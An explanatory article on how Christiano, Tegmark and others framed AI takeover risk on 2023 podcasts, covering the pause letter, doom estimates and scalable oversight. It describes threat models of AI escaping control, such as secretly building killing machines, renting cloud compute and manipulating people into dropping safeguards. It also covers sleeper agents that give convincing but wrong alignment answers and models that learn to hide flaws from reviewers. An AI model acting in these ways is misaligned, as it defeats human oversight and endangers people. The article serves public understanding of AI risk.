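# How Paul Christiano, Connor Leahy and Max Tegmark Presented AI Risk on Podcasts in 2023

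## AI risk reaches long-form podcasts in early 2023

In 2023 Paul Christiano, Connor Leahy and Max Tegmark, who all worked on AI safety, gave long podcast interviews about the danger that advanced AI might kill most people or take control of the world from humanity. The idea was about two decades old, but people had discussed it mostly on specialist blogs and in a few small institutes. Public attention to AI grew after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published what became known as the pause letter, an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

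Podcasts gave guests an hour to three hours to build an argument about AI risk from its premises, which television news could not. Lex Fridman, who interviewed Tegmark, had a research background in AI, but many other hosts came from finance, technology or general-interest broadcasting and had little means of checking what they heard. Eliezer Yudkowsky's February 2023 interview, against which listeners measured most of the later ones, took place on a show about cryptocurrency.

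### The terms of the argument

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, which is a separate problem from making it capable. Developers train a modern model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs score well. They do not write its goals line by line, and they cannot simply read off what goals it ends up with. Scott Alexander gives an example in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In it, developers train an AI to bake cakes, but it ends up wanting a certain arrangement of sugar and fat molecules. Cake satisfies that want at 94%, while a bizarre crystal that no human wants satisfies it at 99.9%. Nobody notices the mismatch as long as the AI can only make cake.

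The best-known alignment method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the original model to give answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF made chatbots far more helpful and polite. One of the main technical disputes of the year was whether it would still work on systems whose answers people can no longer judge.

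Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A speaker's timelines are his estimates of when AI will reach that or some other stated level, and the dates can depend heavily on how that level is described. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but put the 50% date for every occupation at 2116. The two descriptions sound almost identical, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap.

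Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Alexander illustrates a fast takeoff with a system that jumps from an IQ of 90 to 1000 and spends little or no time at 200. In a slow takeoff, moderately clever systems can help with alignment research for years, and their failures can frighten governments into acting. People who expect a fast takeoff tend to be gloomier because it leaves no time for either.

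An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes three such outcomes: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose any meaningful influence over what happens. The paper notes that disempowerment need not begin with a disaster. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity against its will, can therefore be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people go on living.

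The number hosts most liked to ask for was a doom probability, often written p(doom), which is a speaker's stated chance of a disastrous outcome from AI. Two researchers could agree that there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone and a further 15% chance that it takes over but lets most people live, and still give different doom probabilities. If one counted only the first outcome and the other counted any takeover, they would answer 10% and 25%, and a listener would conclude that they disagree.

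Published figures for Christiano's estimate differ. Alexander's essay lists him at 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), drawing on a list in Wikipedia, gives 50% and presents it as the chance of human extinction. Both numbers are compatible with the breakdown Christiano published in April 2023, but the 50% covers much more than extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for making such estimates and that each reflects one person's judgement of timelines, how hard alignment is and how well governments will cope.

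### Yudkowsky on Bankless

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had worked on AI risk for about twenty years, appeared on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless on 20 February 2023, three weeks before GPT-4 came out. The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, titled the episode *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), and it ran for an hour and 38 minutes. ChatGPT did not worry him, but according to the *Full Transcript*, he expected some laboratory to build a system good enough to write its own successor, and the improvements to compound until the result could outthink all of humanity together. He expected such a system to keep quiet, use the internet and a paid stranger to get its first microscopic machines built, and then kill everyone at the same moment. It would not need to hate people, he argued, because nobody knows how to make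 an AI care about them, and an AI that does not care will find another use for their atoms. He compared this to natural selection, which shaped humans only to spread their genes, yet humans invented condoms. He put no percentage on disaster, but said he could see no good outcome unless he was wrong in a way that made the problem easier. He thought that was about as likely as a rocket-builder's mistake sending the rocket twice as high on half the fuel.

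He was much less sure about timing. He said it might be three years or fifteen, though he doubted fifty. He asked almost nothing of the audience, and his one piece of general advice was not to make things worse. Given absolute power for the 2020s, he would shut down the large computing clusters and put the researchers on an island to look for a different kind of AI, but he thought that anyone hoping for a political solution had not understood the technical problem. Adams and Hoffman dropped the crypto part of their agenda because there no longer seemed any point to it. In an introduction recorded afterwards, Adams warned listeners not to continue unless they were ready for an existential crisis, compared himself to a patient hearing a terminal diagnosis, and admitted that he did not know enough to disagree with anything his guest had said. The message hit both hosts hard, but as intelligent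 laymen they were not in a position to test the argument.

Near the end, Adams asked whom else the show should consult for a second opinion. Yudkowsky named Christiano as "the person who actually holds a coherent technical view" opposed to his own, and predicted that Christiano would have a harder time explaining himself in concrete terms. He also suggested the economist Robin Hanson, whom he had debated in the past. Bankless interviewed both men and explicitly presented the Hanson episode as a case for why Yudkowsky was wrong.

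### The spread of estimates in March 2023

Other experts who worried about AI risk did not share Yudkowsky's near-certainty, though anyone who learned about the subject through him might have thought they did. On 13 March 2023 Alexander collected the estimates he could find from people who took the risk seriously, and added his own.

| Person or group | Estimate in Alexander's essay |
|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 2% |
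| Will MacAskill, philosopher | 3% |
| Median machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey | 5–10% |
| Paul Christiano | 10–20% |
| Average person working in AI alignment | about 30% |
| Scott Alexander | about 33% |
| Eli Lifland, competitive forecaster | 35% |
| Holden Karnofsky, philanthropic grant-maker | 50%, on "a somewhat related question" |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 90%, as Alexander reads him |

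Alexander warned that the list made Yudkowsky look more isolated than he was, since other pessimists had either not published a number or were too little known to include. Leahy and Tegmark are not on it. Alexander introduced the entries as views on human extinction, but Karnofsky was answering a different question, and the survey counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

The survey row is the only one based on more than a single person's estimate or a rough average. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) reported a median of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI advances in general, and a median of 10% for the same outcomes from a human failure to control AI. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because failure of control is only one of the ways AI could do such harm. Grace explained that different people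 had answered each question and that opinion was close to the boundary between 5% and 10%. The groups were small, with 149 and 162 people. In the much larger survey of October 2023, respondents still gave slightly higher answers to the narrower question, with 51% giving at least a 10% chance of such an outcome from loss of control, compared with 47% for AI advances in general. Grace and colleagues also found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, so people who feared extinction were often broadly hopeful too.

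Some estimates were also lower than 2%. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 exercise in which 88 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in prediction contests, gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100, while AI specialists gave 3%. Christiano's 10–20% is high compared with these figures and seems moderate only compared with Yudkowsky's estimate.

Alexander's reasons for settling near a third help show why estimates differ. He argues that an AI able to invent weapons that kill everyone, while hiding from people who would switch it off, would have to be far cleverer than any human genius. Before it arrives, there should be many systems at about genius level that are at least roughly cooperative, and people could set them to work on alignment and defences. Pessimists reply that some of these systems may be sleeper agents, which have the wrong goals but behave well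 until they can win. If asked to solve alignment, a sleeper agent would give a convincing but wrong answer. A person's estimate depends largely on how much weight he gives to this possibility and how much time he expects between the arrival of the helpful systems and that of an AI able to kill everyone. In 2023 there was very little direct evidence about either.

### The three guests and the five questions

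Paul Christiano came to the podcasts from technical research. He took a doctorate in learning theory (Filan, 2021) and then went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team working on the alignment of language models. He is one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2023 he headed the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit he had founded after leaving OpenAI.

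Connor Leahy was the chief executive of Conjecture, a London start-up he had co-founded in 2022 to work on alignment. He had earlier helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built large language models and gave them away, so he knew first-hand how little it took to make one. Yudkowsky mentioned on Bankless that he might work at Conjecture next.

Max Tegmark was a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had moved much of his research into machine learning. He was also president and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had published an open letter calling for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 before his interviews in the spring of 2023.

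The three men spoke to different hosts, at different lengths and for different purposes. Answering the same five questions about each interview gives a better comparison than judging who sounded calm and who sounded frightened, which is a poor guide to what each man believed.

1. How likely does the guest say disaster is? The answer needs its definition attached, and declining to give a number, as Yudkowsky did on Bankless, is informative too.

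2. How soon does he expect it? A date means little until he has said what AI will be able to do by then, and whether he offers it as a forecast or as a guess.

3. By what chain of events? Yudkowsky told Adams that superintelligence would kill everyone before lesser systems had killed a million people. On that view no warning disaster comes first to change minds. Someone who expects AI to fail visibly and often on the way up has grounds for thinking that society will get a chance to respond.

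4. What does he ask the listener to support? It might be more research, a law, a halt to training or nothing in particular, and the request ought to follow from the chain of events he has described.

5. How does he answer a doubting question? Adams asked Yudkowsky why people could not build good AIs to fight the bad ones, and the reply was that nobody knows how to build a good one. Adams then asked why developers could not all agree to be careful, since the world had so far avoided nuclear war. Yudkowsky said that AI was much harder, and asked him to imagine nuclear weapons made from laundry detergent, a substance that anyone can buy, that spits out gold as the pile grows, and that sets fire to the atmosphere at some size which nobody can calculate beforehand.

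## April 2023: Max Tegmark argues for a pause on Lex Fridman's podcast

Max Tegmark went on Lex Fridman's podcast to ask for the pause that his Future of Life Institute had called for in an open letter about three weeks earlier. Yudkowsky, who had appeared on Bankless less than two months before, had asked almost nothing of his audience. Fridman's *Max Tegmark* (2023) came out on 13 April as episode 371 and ran for two hours and 53 minutes. Tegmark had been Fridman's first guest, and the two talked as friends.

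According to the chapter list on the Lex Fridman Podcast website, Fridman and Tegmark spent the first half-hour on alien civilisations and Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. They then spent 25 minutes on the letter, nearly half an hour on whether anyone could keep control of advanced AI, and eleven minutes on regulation. The chapter on how AI might kill all humans starts after two hours and 13 minutes and lasts about ten minutes.

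### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every major developer to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The rules were meant to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research.

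The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published on 31 March, conceded that the regulatory work would take longer than six months. The institute hoped that companies would use the pause to agree on how to proceed more safely, and that the proposal would build political will for the rest of the work. It also argued that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up with the leading companies.

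It fits badly with the standard of proof, though. In 2023 nobody knew how to show beyond a reasonable doubt that a system more capable than GPT-4 was safe, and there was no reason to expect an answer by the autumn. The words "at least" allow an extension, but the institute did not say in the letter who would decide on one, or what should happen if the rules weren't ready after six months.

The request was narrower than many people assumed. It would have left ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the market and would not have affected most AI research, since only a handful of companies could train anything larger. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed. By the end of March the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories, and the total number of signatories later reached 31,810.

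### The competition trap

According to Video Highlight's *Max Tegmark*, an automated summary of the episode, Tegmark called the heads of the AI companies idealistic people who saw huge potential in AI and had become trapped in a race to the bottom. He called the trap Moloch, a name he took from *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander. Moloch is a god in the Bible to whom parents sacrificed their children. In this usage, the name stands for any situation in which competition drives everyone towards a result that none of them wants.

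One of Tegmark's examples was overfishing. Each crew does better by catching more, whatever the other crews do, until no fish are left. Another was the beauty filter, which influencers feel obliged to use once their competitors use it. He thought social media companies had been caught in the same way, because a company with a less manipulative algorithm would have lost advertising revenue to one that kept people angry and scrolling.

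Applying this to AI, he argued that a company that slows down on its own loses market share. Its shareholders can replace an executive who lets that happen, so executives at competing companies all keep going even when they are worried. Public pressure on the whole industry would give them a justification to stop together, so nobody would fall behind. In a clip from the interview, transcribed as *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, Tegmark said that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both acknowledged great risks and wanted to slow down once AI became frightening. He said Moloch was making them "go a little faster than they're comfortable with".

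Whether a pause could hold depends on what a worried company would do if it knew its rivals had stopped. With only two companies, if each would prefer to stop once the other had, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game. They lack only confidence in each other, which public promises from both might provide. If each would rather race ahead while the other stood still, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and promises would do little without inspections and penalties.

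The institute's staff wrote the FAQ as if the companies were in the first situation. They believed that the laboratories "themselves would like a pause" and that the pressure would ease if all of them publicly committed to one. The letter's provisions for verification and a government moratorium make more sense in the second situation.

The companies' first reactions did not show which kind of game they were in, because an executive in either kind would refuse to commit to a pause until he had seen his competitors agree. When Fortune (2023) covered the letter on 29 March, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. Two days later, Mollman (2023) reported that Google's Sundar Pichai would not commit to a pause.

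Tegmark also told Fridman that people were wrong to call the contest an arms race. He called it a suicide race, because whoever built an uncontrollable AI first would lose along with everyone else. This is a stronger claim than the one about Moloch. Overfishing continues because each crew gains from the extra catch, but AI executives would lose most of their reason to race if they really believed that the winner would lose control of what he had built. The trap therefore works only on people who expect to stay in control, or who at least think they would manage it better than their rivals. Part of Tegmark's task was to persuade these people that they were wrong.

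### Why he thought time was short

Tegmark described the problem as a race between the growing power of AI and the growing wisdom with which people manage it. He had hoped to win by speeding up the wisdom. By 2023, he said, AI had advanced faster than many people expected, while lawmaking and technical safety research had both gone more slowly. Much of that research had assumed that large language models could not get all the way to AGI, and that developers would therefore need a kind of AI that people could understand, perhaps one that could prove its own safety. The assumption about language models now looked doubtful. He was "quite confident" that a safe version was possible, but not at the current pace, which he compared to an out-of-control express train.

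GPT-4 alarmed Tegmark partly because its design seemed crude. In the type of network behind it, information flows one way through a fixed series of layers, which limits the number of logical steps the model can take before producing each word. A model can partly overcome this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. Researchers studying the insides of such networks had also found that they stored simple facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, very inefficiently. Tegmark thought the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had come from a few small fixes rather than a new architecture. He argued that if such a crude system could reason this well, a few more small fixes might improve it greatly.

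This is a good reason to think improvement was possible, but a weaker reason to think it would come soon, since people can know a design is wasteful for years before they find a better one. The same objection applies to a similar point he made that September, that the human brain runs on about 20 watts.

Tegmark relied on other people's forecasts for when AGI would arrive. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, an interview for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2023) asked him whether AGI would really arrive as fast as some people expected. Tegmark said he did not know, but cited the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users then expected AGI in 2026 and superintelligence within a year of it. He also said that company leaders and leading researchers had privately moved their estimates from decades to a year or two.

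He also used AGI in two senses. In the Semafor interview he described it as a machine with enough language and common knowledge to fool a human, and said GPT-4 had already achieved this. A moment later he gave 2026 as the predicted date for AGI. A reader who missed the change of meaning could not tell whether the dangerous threshold was in the past or the future.

### How people would lose control

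In the clip, Fridman challenged Tegmark most directly with the view of Altman, whom he had also interviewed. Altman thought companies should release models early and openly while they are still fairly stupid, learn as much as possible from how people use them, and stop when signs of human-level intelligence appear.

Tegmark answered by listing things that safety researchers had long warned developers never to do. The first was to teach an AI to write code, because that is a step towards self-improving AI. The second was to connect it to the internet. The third, which he credited to the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, was to let it learn human psychology and how to manipulate people. After each he said something like "oops", because companies had already done it. Social media recommendation systems had learned which posts make people angry enough to stay, because anger sold advertising.

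The list is evidence against the last part of Altman's plan, because it is hard to trust an industry that has already crossed three lines to notice the fourth. It does not address the first part. People learned a great deal about how language models fail from their widespread use, and Tegmark did not explain how they could have learned it during a pause.

Tegmark's own account of how AI could become dangerous relies on the same three abilities. An AI that writes good code can help to build a better AI. He thought that people would use large language models to build the dangerous systems, or that the models would do so themselves, but he did not expect those systems to resemble language models at all. His book *Life 3.0* classifies life by what it can redesign in itself. Bacteria learn nothing during their lives, humans can replace their own "software" by learning, and an advanced AI could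 replace both its software and its hardware. When Fridman suggested that GPT-4 might already be able to change everything by writing programs, Tegmark replied that a system needing more hardware could rent it in the cloud and pay by selling its services. Skill at manipulation mostly helped some humans to exploit others in 2023, but it might eventually let an AI persuade people to lift whatever precautions they had taken against it.

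For the ending, Tegmark told a story about Neanderthals with advanced biotechnology who decide to create *Homo sapiens*, who will be smarter and can help with predators and improve the caves. An elder worries that the newcomers will outsmart them and that no Neanderthals will be left. The others call him a scaremonger. They say the new people will be grateful to their creators and will get nicer as they get smarter, and that the two babies in front of them are obviously harmless. Tegmark compared GPT-4 to one of those babies. He was not afraid of GPT-4 itself, which answers the complaint that the letter's supporters were treating a chatbot as a mortal danger.

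The Neanderthals in Tegmark's story lose without anyone planning a massacre, because something more capable now shares their world and does not need them. Tegmark spoke in the same way about people becoming so obsolete that eventually there are none. Yudkowsky's version, in which everyone dies at the same moment, is more frightening but easier to attack, because it depends on more specific events. But Tegmark's parable leaves out the hardest question, which is whether people can shape what their successors will want. His Neanderthals don't try to influence their children's goals and just hope for the best, whereas AI developers at least train their models to be helpful, though that training may not last.

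### Confidence without a percentage

Fridman asked whether even Pichai or Altman would lose control of an AGI that his company built. Tegmark said he was "very confident they're going to lose control" if it came very soon and as a black box that nobody understands. He also described the arrival of AGI as a fork in the road, and said it could be the best thing ever to happen to humanity or the end of it.

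Neither statement gives a probability of doom. The first is conditional, so deriving one from it would require knowing how likely Tegmark thought AGI was to come soon and in that form, and how often a loss of control would end in extinction. He gave no percentage to Albergotti either. His confidence is evidence that he thought the current course very dangerous, but because he believed a slower approach could succeed, it is much weaker evidence of his overall estimate, which would include the possibility of changing course.

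### Manner, and Fridman's part in it

Tegmark spoke about AI far more personally than this summary of his argument suggests. Early in the conversation, he described going through his parents' belongings after they died and asking whether the things they had spent so much time on had been worth it. He wanted his own work to be either enjoyable or meaningful to humanity. When he discussed building a species that might get rid of ours, he asked why people could not have "a little bit of pride in our species damn it". He also laughed a good deal. He had loved a recent joke of Yudkowsky's about people who used to assure him that developers would obviously keep a powerful AI off the internet.

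Tegmark called himself an optimist and blamed incentives rather than bad people. He said AI could cure diseases and make everyone richer if developers took their time, and the pause letter ends with the hope of "a long AI summer". Adams had warned the Bankless audience to expect an existential crisis. This episode has no comparable warning, although Tegmark thought that extinction was a real possibility and that AGI was perhaps very close.

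Fridman knew enough about AI to test Tegmark's argument, but he spent much of the clip developing it. He compared social media users to rats in an experiment, feeding data to a machine that learns how to control them. He also suggested that GPT-4 might already be enough to change everything, which was further than Tegmark would go. He presented the case for releasing models early as Altman's, and after Tegmark replied, he moved on to whether anyone could repair social media. Tegmark thought that people could and had to, because people who cannot hold a constructive conversation will not agree about AI.

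### Objections to the letter

In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute answered most of the common complaints, some better than others.

One complaint was that the letter did the companies' marketing for them by feeding the hype about AI. The staff replied that many leading scientists believed AGI was possible, that the companies were openly trying to build it, and that no law of nature prevented it. They added that they might be wrong, but the consequences would be profound if they were right. This was a reasonable case for preparing, though it will not persuade a reader who thinks AGI is very unlikely.

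Other critics thought that talk of extinction distracted people from the harm AI was already doing. The institute's staff listed discrimination, misinformation, job losses and the concentration of economic power among their concerns, and pointed to their support for the European Union's AI Act. The first work cited in the letter is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. This is a fair defence against the charge of indifference. But a halt to training models larger than GPT-4 does nothing for people whom existing systems treat unfairly, and the institute had expressly left those systems in use. Critics who cared most about these people had good reason to think that the letter's main request wasn't meant to help them.

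Another problem was how to define "more powerful than GPT-4". The staff suggested limiting the total computation used in a training run, which most researchers accepted as a rough measure of a model's power. Such a limit is fairly easy to check, but Tegmark believed that small changes in design could produce large gains without more computation, which weakens the case for it. In September, Albergotti asked him whether the trend towards smaller and more efficient models was encouraging. Tegmark said it made everything scarier, and compared such models to nuclear weapons that fit in a suitcase.

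Many people objected that a pause would help rivals, above all China. The staff replied in the FAQ that six months was not long enough for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by building something uncontrollable. The first reply works only for a short pause, and in making it the staff accepted that a lead is worth having. The second would justify a pause of any length, but only to someone who already agrees about the danger.

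Tegmark had a third reply, which does not depend on the first two. He told Albergotti that the Chinese Communist Party wanted above all to stay in power and was terrified that a Chinese company would build a superintelligence and overthrow it. It had already cracked down on its technology companies harder than the United States had. He made the same point to Fridman, citing a Chinese scientist whom the authorities had jailed for experimenting on human reproduction. On this view, each government would restrain its own companies out of self-interest, and talks between governments could come later, as they had between Washington and Moscow over nuclear weapons. The argument is serious, but a government that fears an independent company may be willing to build the same technology under its own control.

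The institute's favourite precedent for a pause was the Asilomar conference of 1975. Biologists had stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and at the conference they agreed on rules for resuming them safely. The field then flourished. Asilomar shows that scientists can pause their work, but the biologists did not answer to shareholders, and Tegmark himself said that AI executives could not stop because of theirs.

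The launch had also damaged the letter's authority. Someone shared the text on social media before the institute was ready, pranksters added the names of people who had never signed, and some genuine signatories publicly qualified their support. The institute improved its checks and said it did not expect everyone who signed to agree with every word.

### Tegmark's account six months later

When Albergotti interviewed Tegmark in September 2023, the six months were over and nobody had paused. Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make people feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down. He said many had kept quiet for fear of being called Luddites. By that standard, he thought the letter was an overwhelming success. The US Senate had held hearings, Britain was about to host the first international summit on AI safety, and he cited a poll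 in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

Tegmark did not invent the aim of building political will afterwards. The staff had said in March that the proposal could help to do this. But they had also called a pause by the competing companies their "central hope", so it is natural to suspect him of redefining a failure. The two aims are also in tension. Tegmark had argued to Fridman that public pressure would let trapped executives stop, and a listener would have taken this as a plan rather than as a way of starting a conversation.

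By September he was asking for permanent regulation. He wanted "an FDA for AI", first in individual countries and then internationally. Companies would have to show that their systems were safe before releasing them, as drug companies must do for the Food and Drug Administration before selling a new medicine. Those that could not yet meet the standard would have to wait, which would create a pause without anyone having to declare one. Some developers preferred to write their own conditions, in the responsible scaling policies that appeared that autumn. Tegmark also wanted governments to know who was buying large numbers of AI chips, and companies to be liable for the harm their systems did.

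Albergotti pressed Tegmark harder than Fridman had. He pointed out that a dangerous AI would already exist by the time anyone could test it. Tegmark replied that governments also regulate research on dangerous viruses, before there is any product. Albergotti then said that a laboratory leak had killed many people despite such rules, apparently assuming the disputed theory that Covid-19 came from a lab. Tegmark said this was a reason for stricter rules, and that the United States had none for AI.

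Albergotti asked Tegmark whether a lawsuit would come too late. Tegmark agreed that it would for extinction, but he expected many lesser disasters first, and thought that holding companies liable for those would slow them down and teach them caution. Yudkowsky had told Adams that no such warnings would come. If Yudkowsky was right, rules that rely on companies learning from experience are nearly useless, and Tegmark's programme after 2023 depends heavily on Yudkowsky being wrong.

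Tegmark still believed in the competition trap, and he now described it as driving towards a cliff in thick fog, with a lot of money just over the edge. He said many of the drivers thought that whoever got there first would gain enough power to stop the cars behind. This explains why people who understand the danger might still want to win, which he had not explained to Fridman.

### From a pause to a slower pace, 2023–2026

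The industry never carried out the six-month pause. In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute lists 134,015 signatures for the statement, more than four times as many as for the 2023 letter.

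The newer request is much more radical in one way, since it has no end date. It is milder in another, because a company could keep training larger models under the prohibition as long as they fell short of superintelligence, whereas the 2023 letter would have stopped the next generation of models at once. Deciding which models the prohibition covers would be harder than deciding which are "more powerful than GPT-4", because developers may not know before training a model whether it will be superintelligent. The condition about public support is also new. In 2023 the institute complained that unelected technology leaders were making decisions for everyone, but it asked only for proof of safety, so a safe superintelligence that the public did not want would have met its conditions.

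Tegmark also moved further from asking companies to restrain themselves. In February 2026, responding to an ultimatum from the US Department of War, he said that people's safety and basic rights should not depend on a company's internal policy and that lawmakers should make the limits law.

In the summer of 2026, people inside the companies began making similar requests in more cautious language. In July, employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a developer founded by former OpenAI researchers, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the speed of progress, and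 global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

Amodei wanted the speed of development to be managed, but he did not propose a pause of fixed length or name a model as the limit. His essay supports what Tegmark had told Fridman about executives who would like to go more slowly. It also shows the same obstacle, since no company can by itself take the two steps that most directly affect speed.

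In 2023 the institute had wanted governments to step in at this point. By 14 September 2026 President Donald Trump had rejected the idea, Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The institute had asked for outside audits in 2023, but the accord is voluntary, and none of its reported terms limits what a company may train.

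## April 2023: Paul Christiano gives his probabilities on Bankless

Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman interviewed Paul Christiano on Bankless about two months after Yudkowsky had suggested him for a second opinion. Bankless released the episode to subscribers on 22 April 2023 and to everyone else on 24 April, eleven days after Fridman released his conversation with Tegmark. The general release of Bankless' *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023) runs about an hour and 50 minutes. The hosts wanted to know how big the alignment problem was, how hard it was, and whether anyone could solve it.

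In Bankless's chapter list, the chapter on the likelihood of death by AI starts nine minutes in and lasts about two minutes. Christiano and the hosts later spent roughly half an hour on possible solutions, but journalists wrote about the percentages, so people who only read about the interview learned almost nothing about that discussion.

### Two answers about the chance of disaster

The hosts asked Christiano how likely a "full-out Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario" was. According to Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (2023), he replied that there was maybe a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with "many [or] most humans dead", and that he took it quite seriously. Yudkowsky expected everyone to die, so Christiano's estimate covered a somewhat broader event than the hosts had asked about.

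He then said he expected a slower takeoff than Yudkowsky, who believed in an extremely fast transformation once AI arrived. Christiano imagined "something more like a year's transition", beginning with AI systems that were "a pretty big deal", after which change would keep accelerating. A year is still short compared with the time it can take to pass a law. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act two years before the interview, and legislators were still negotiating it.

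Christiano said that if change came that fast, many things might feel like AI problems because they happened so soon after people built AI. Overall, he said, "maybe you're getting more up to a 50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level.

Christiano's 50/50 estimate is higher than his 10–20% because it also covers disasters that AI helps to cause without taking over. For example, if AI let scientists do fifty years of work in five, countries that would have had decades to adapt to each new weapon would get several at once, and might fight a catastrophic war with them.

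The 50/50 estimate also applies only once human-level AI exists. Christiano did not assume that this would be soon. That October, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave timelines of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

### Scalable oversight

The episode's longest chapter, at about twelve minutes, is on scalable oversight, which means methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks too difficult to judge unaided. Christiano had worked on this problem for years, partly because RLHF works only as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones.

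To illustrate the problem in a 2018 interview, Christiano described an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument nobody can follow. The people in charge can either approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or reject whatever they do not understand and permanently give up much of what the AI could do for them.

Training can make this worse. Suppose a model writes a thousand programs, and fifty have a security flaw that reviewers can't find. The reviewers will rate those fifty as highly as the rest. If the flawed programs run faster, the reviewers will prefer them, and further training will make the flaw more common. The model learns to write programs that look good to reviewers, even if they have flaws the reviewers can't detect.

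In his 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano defined alignment by what an AI is trying to do. On that view, a model that is only trying to please its reviewers is misaligned even when all its answers are right. Nobody can tell it from an aligned model until it gets a task where pleasing the reviewers and helping them require different answers.

One remedy is to give the reviewers AI assistants. A person cannot check a 300-page technical report in an afternoon, but assistants can each check a chapter or a calculation and summarise what they find. If the person and the assistants together judge better than the person alone, developers can use their joint judgement to train a better model. Copies of that model can then assist with harder tasks, and developers can repeat the process. Christiano called this iterated amplification.

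He also helped develop debate, a method in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides who won. Each AI has a reason to find the weakest step in the other's argument, so the judge can focus on that step without mastering the whole subject. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than to expose.

Both methods have serious weaknesses. Small errors accumulate when people break a task into many parts. If an answer depends on a hundred separate checks and each is right 99% of the time, all hundred will be right only about 37% of the time. In a debate, a judge may choose the more persuasive AI over the more truthful one. Neither method does much about the sleeper agents that worried Alexander's pessimists, since a sleeper agent would give good answers while people were checking.

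The episode also has chapters on training AIs to be bad and on the inside of neural networks. Both kinds of research could help detect sleeper agents. Researchers can train a model to misbehave and see whether their checks catch it, or they can try to infer a model's aims from its internal workings rather than its answers.

Christiano's estimates did not depend on any of these methods succeeding. When a reader asked him soon afterwards how much his hopes depended on future alignment research, including that of his own Alignment Research Center, he replied that his predictions had little to do with any research then under way. He thought it was unclear how hard the problem would be. For example, nobody knew whether a model trained to answer easy questions honestly would also answer hard ones honestly. He had little sympathy for people who were confident either that the danger was real and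 hard to fix or that it wasn't.

### How Bankless presented the episode

On the day subscribers received the episode, Hoffman wrote in the Bankless newsletter piece *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano* that he was "sounding the alarm". He called Christiano the leading expert on solving the alignment problem. He reported a 10–20% chance that misaligned AI would lead to a catastrophe for the human race, but did not mention the 50/50 figure.

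Hoffman described the odds as "low(ish)", then said there was a lot to lose in that 10–20%. A person can think disaster unlikely and still consider it one of the most urgent problems in the world, because a 15% chance of losing half of the world's eight billion people amounts to 600 million deaths on average.

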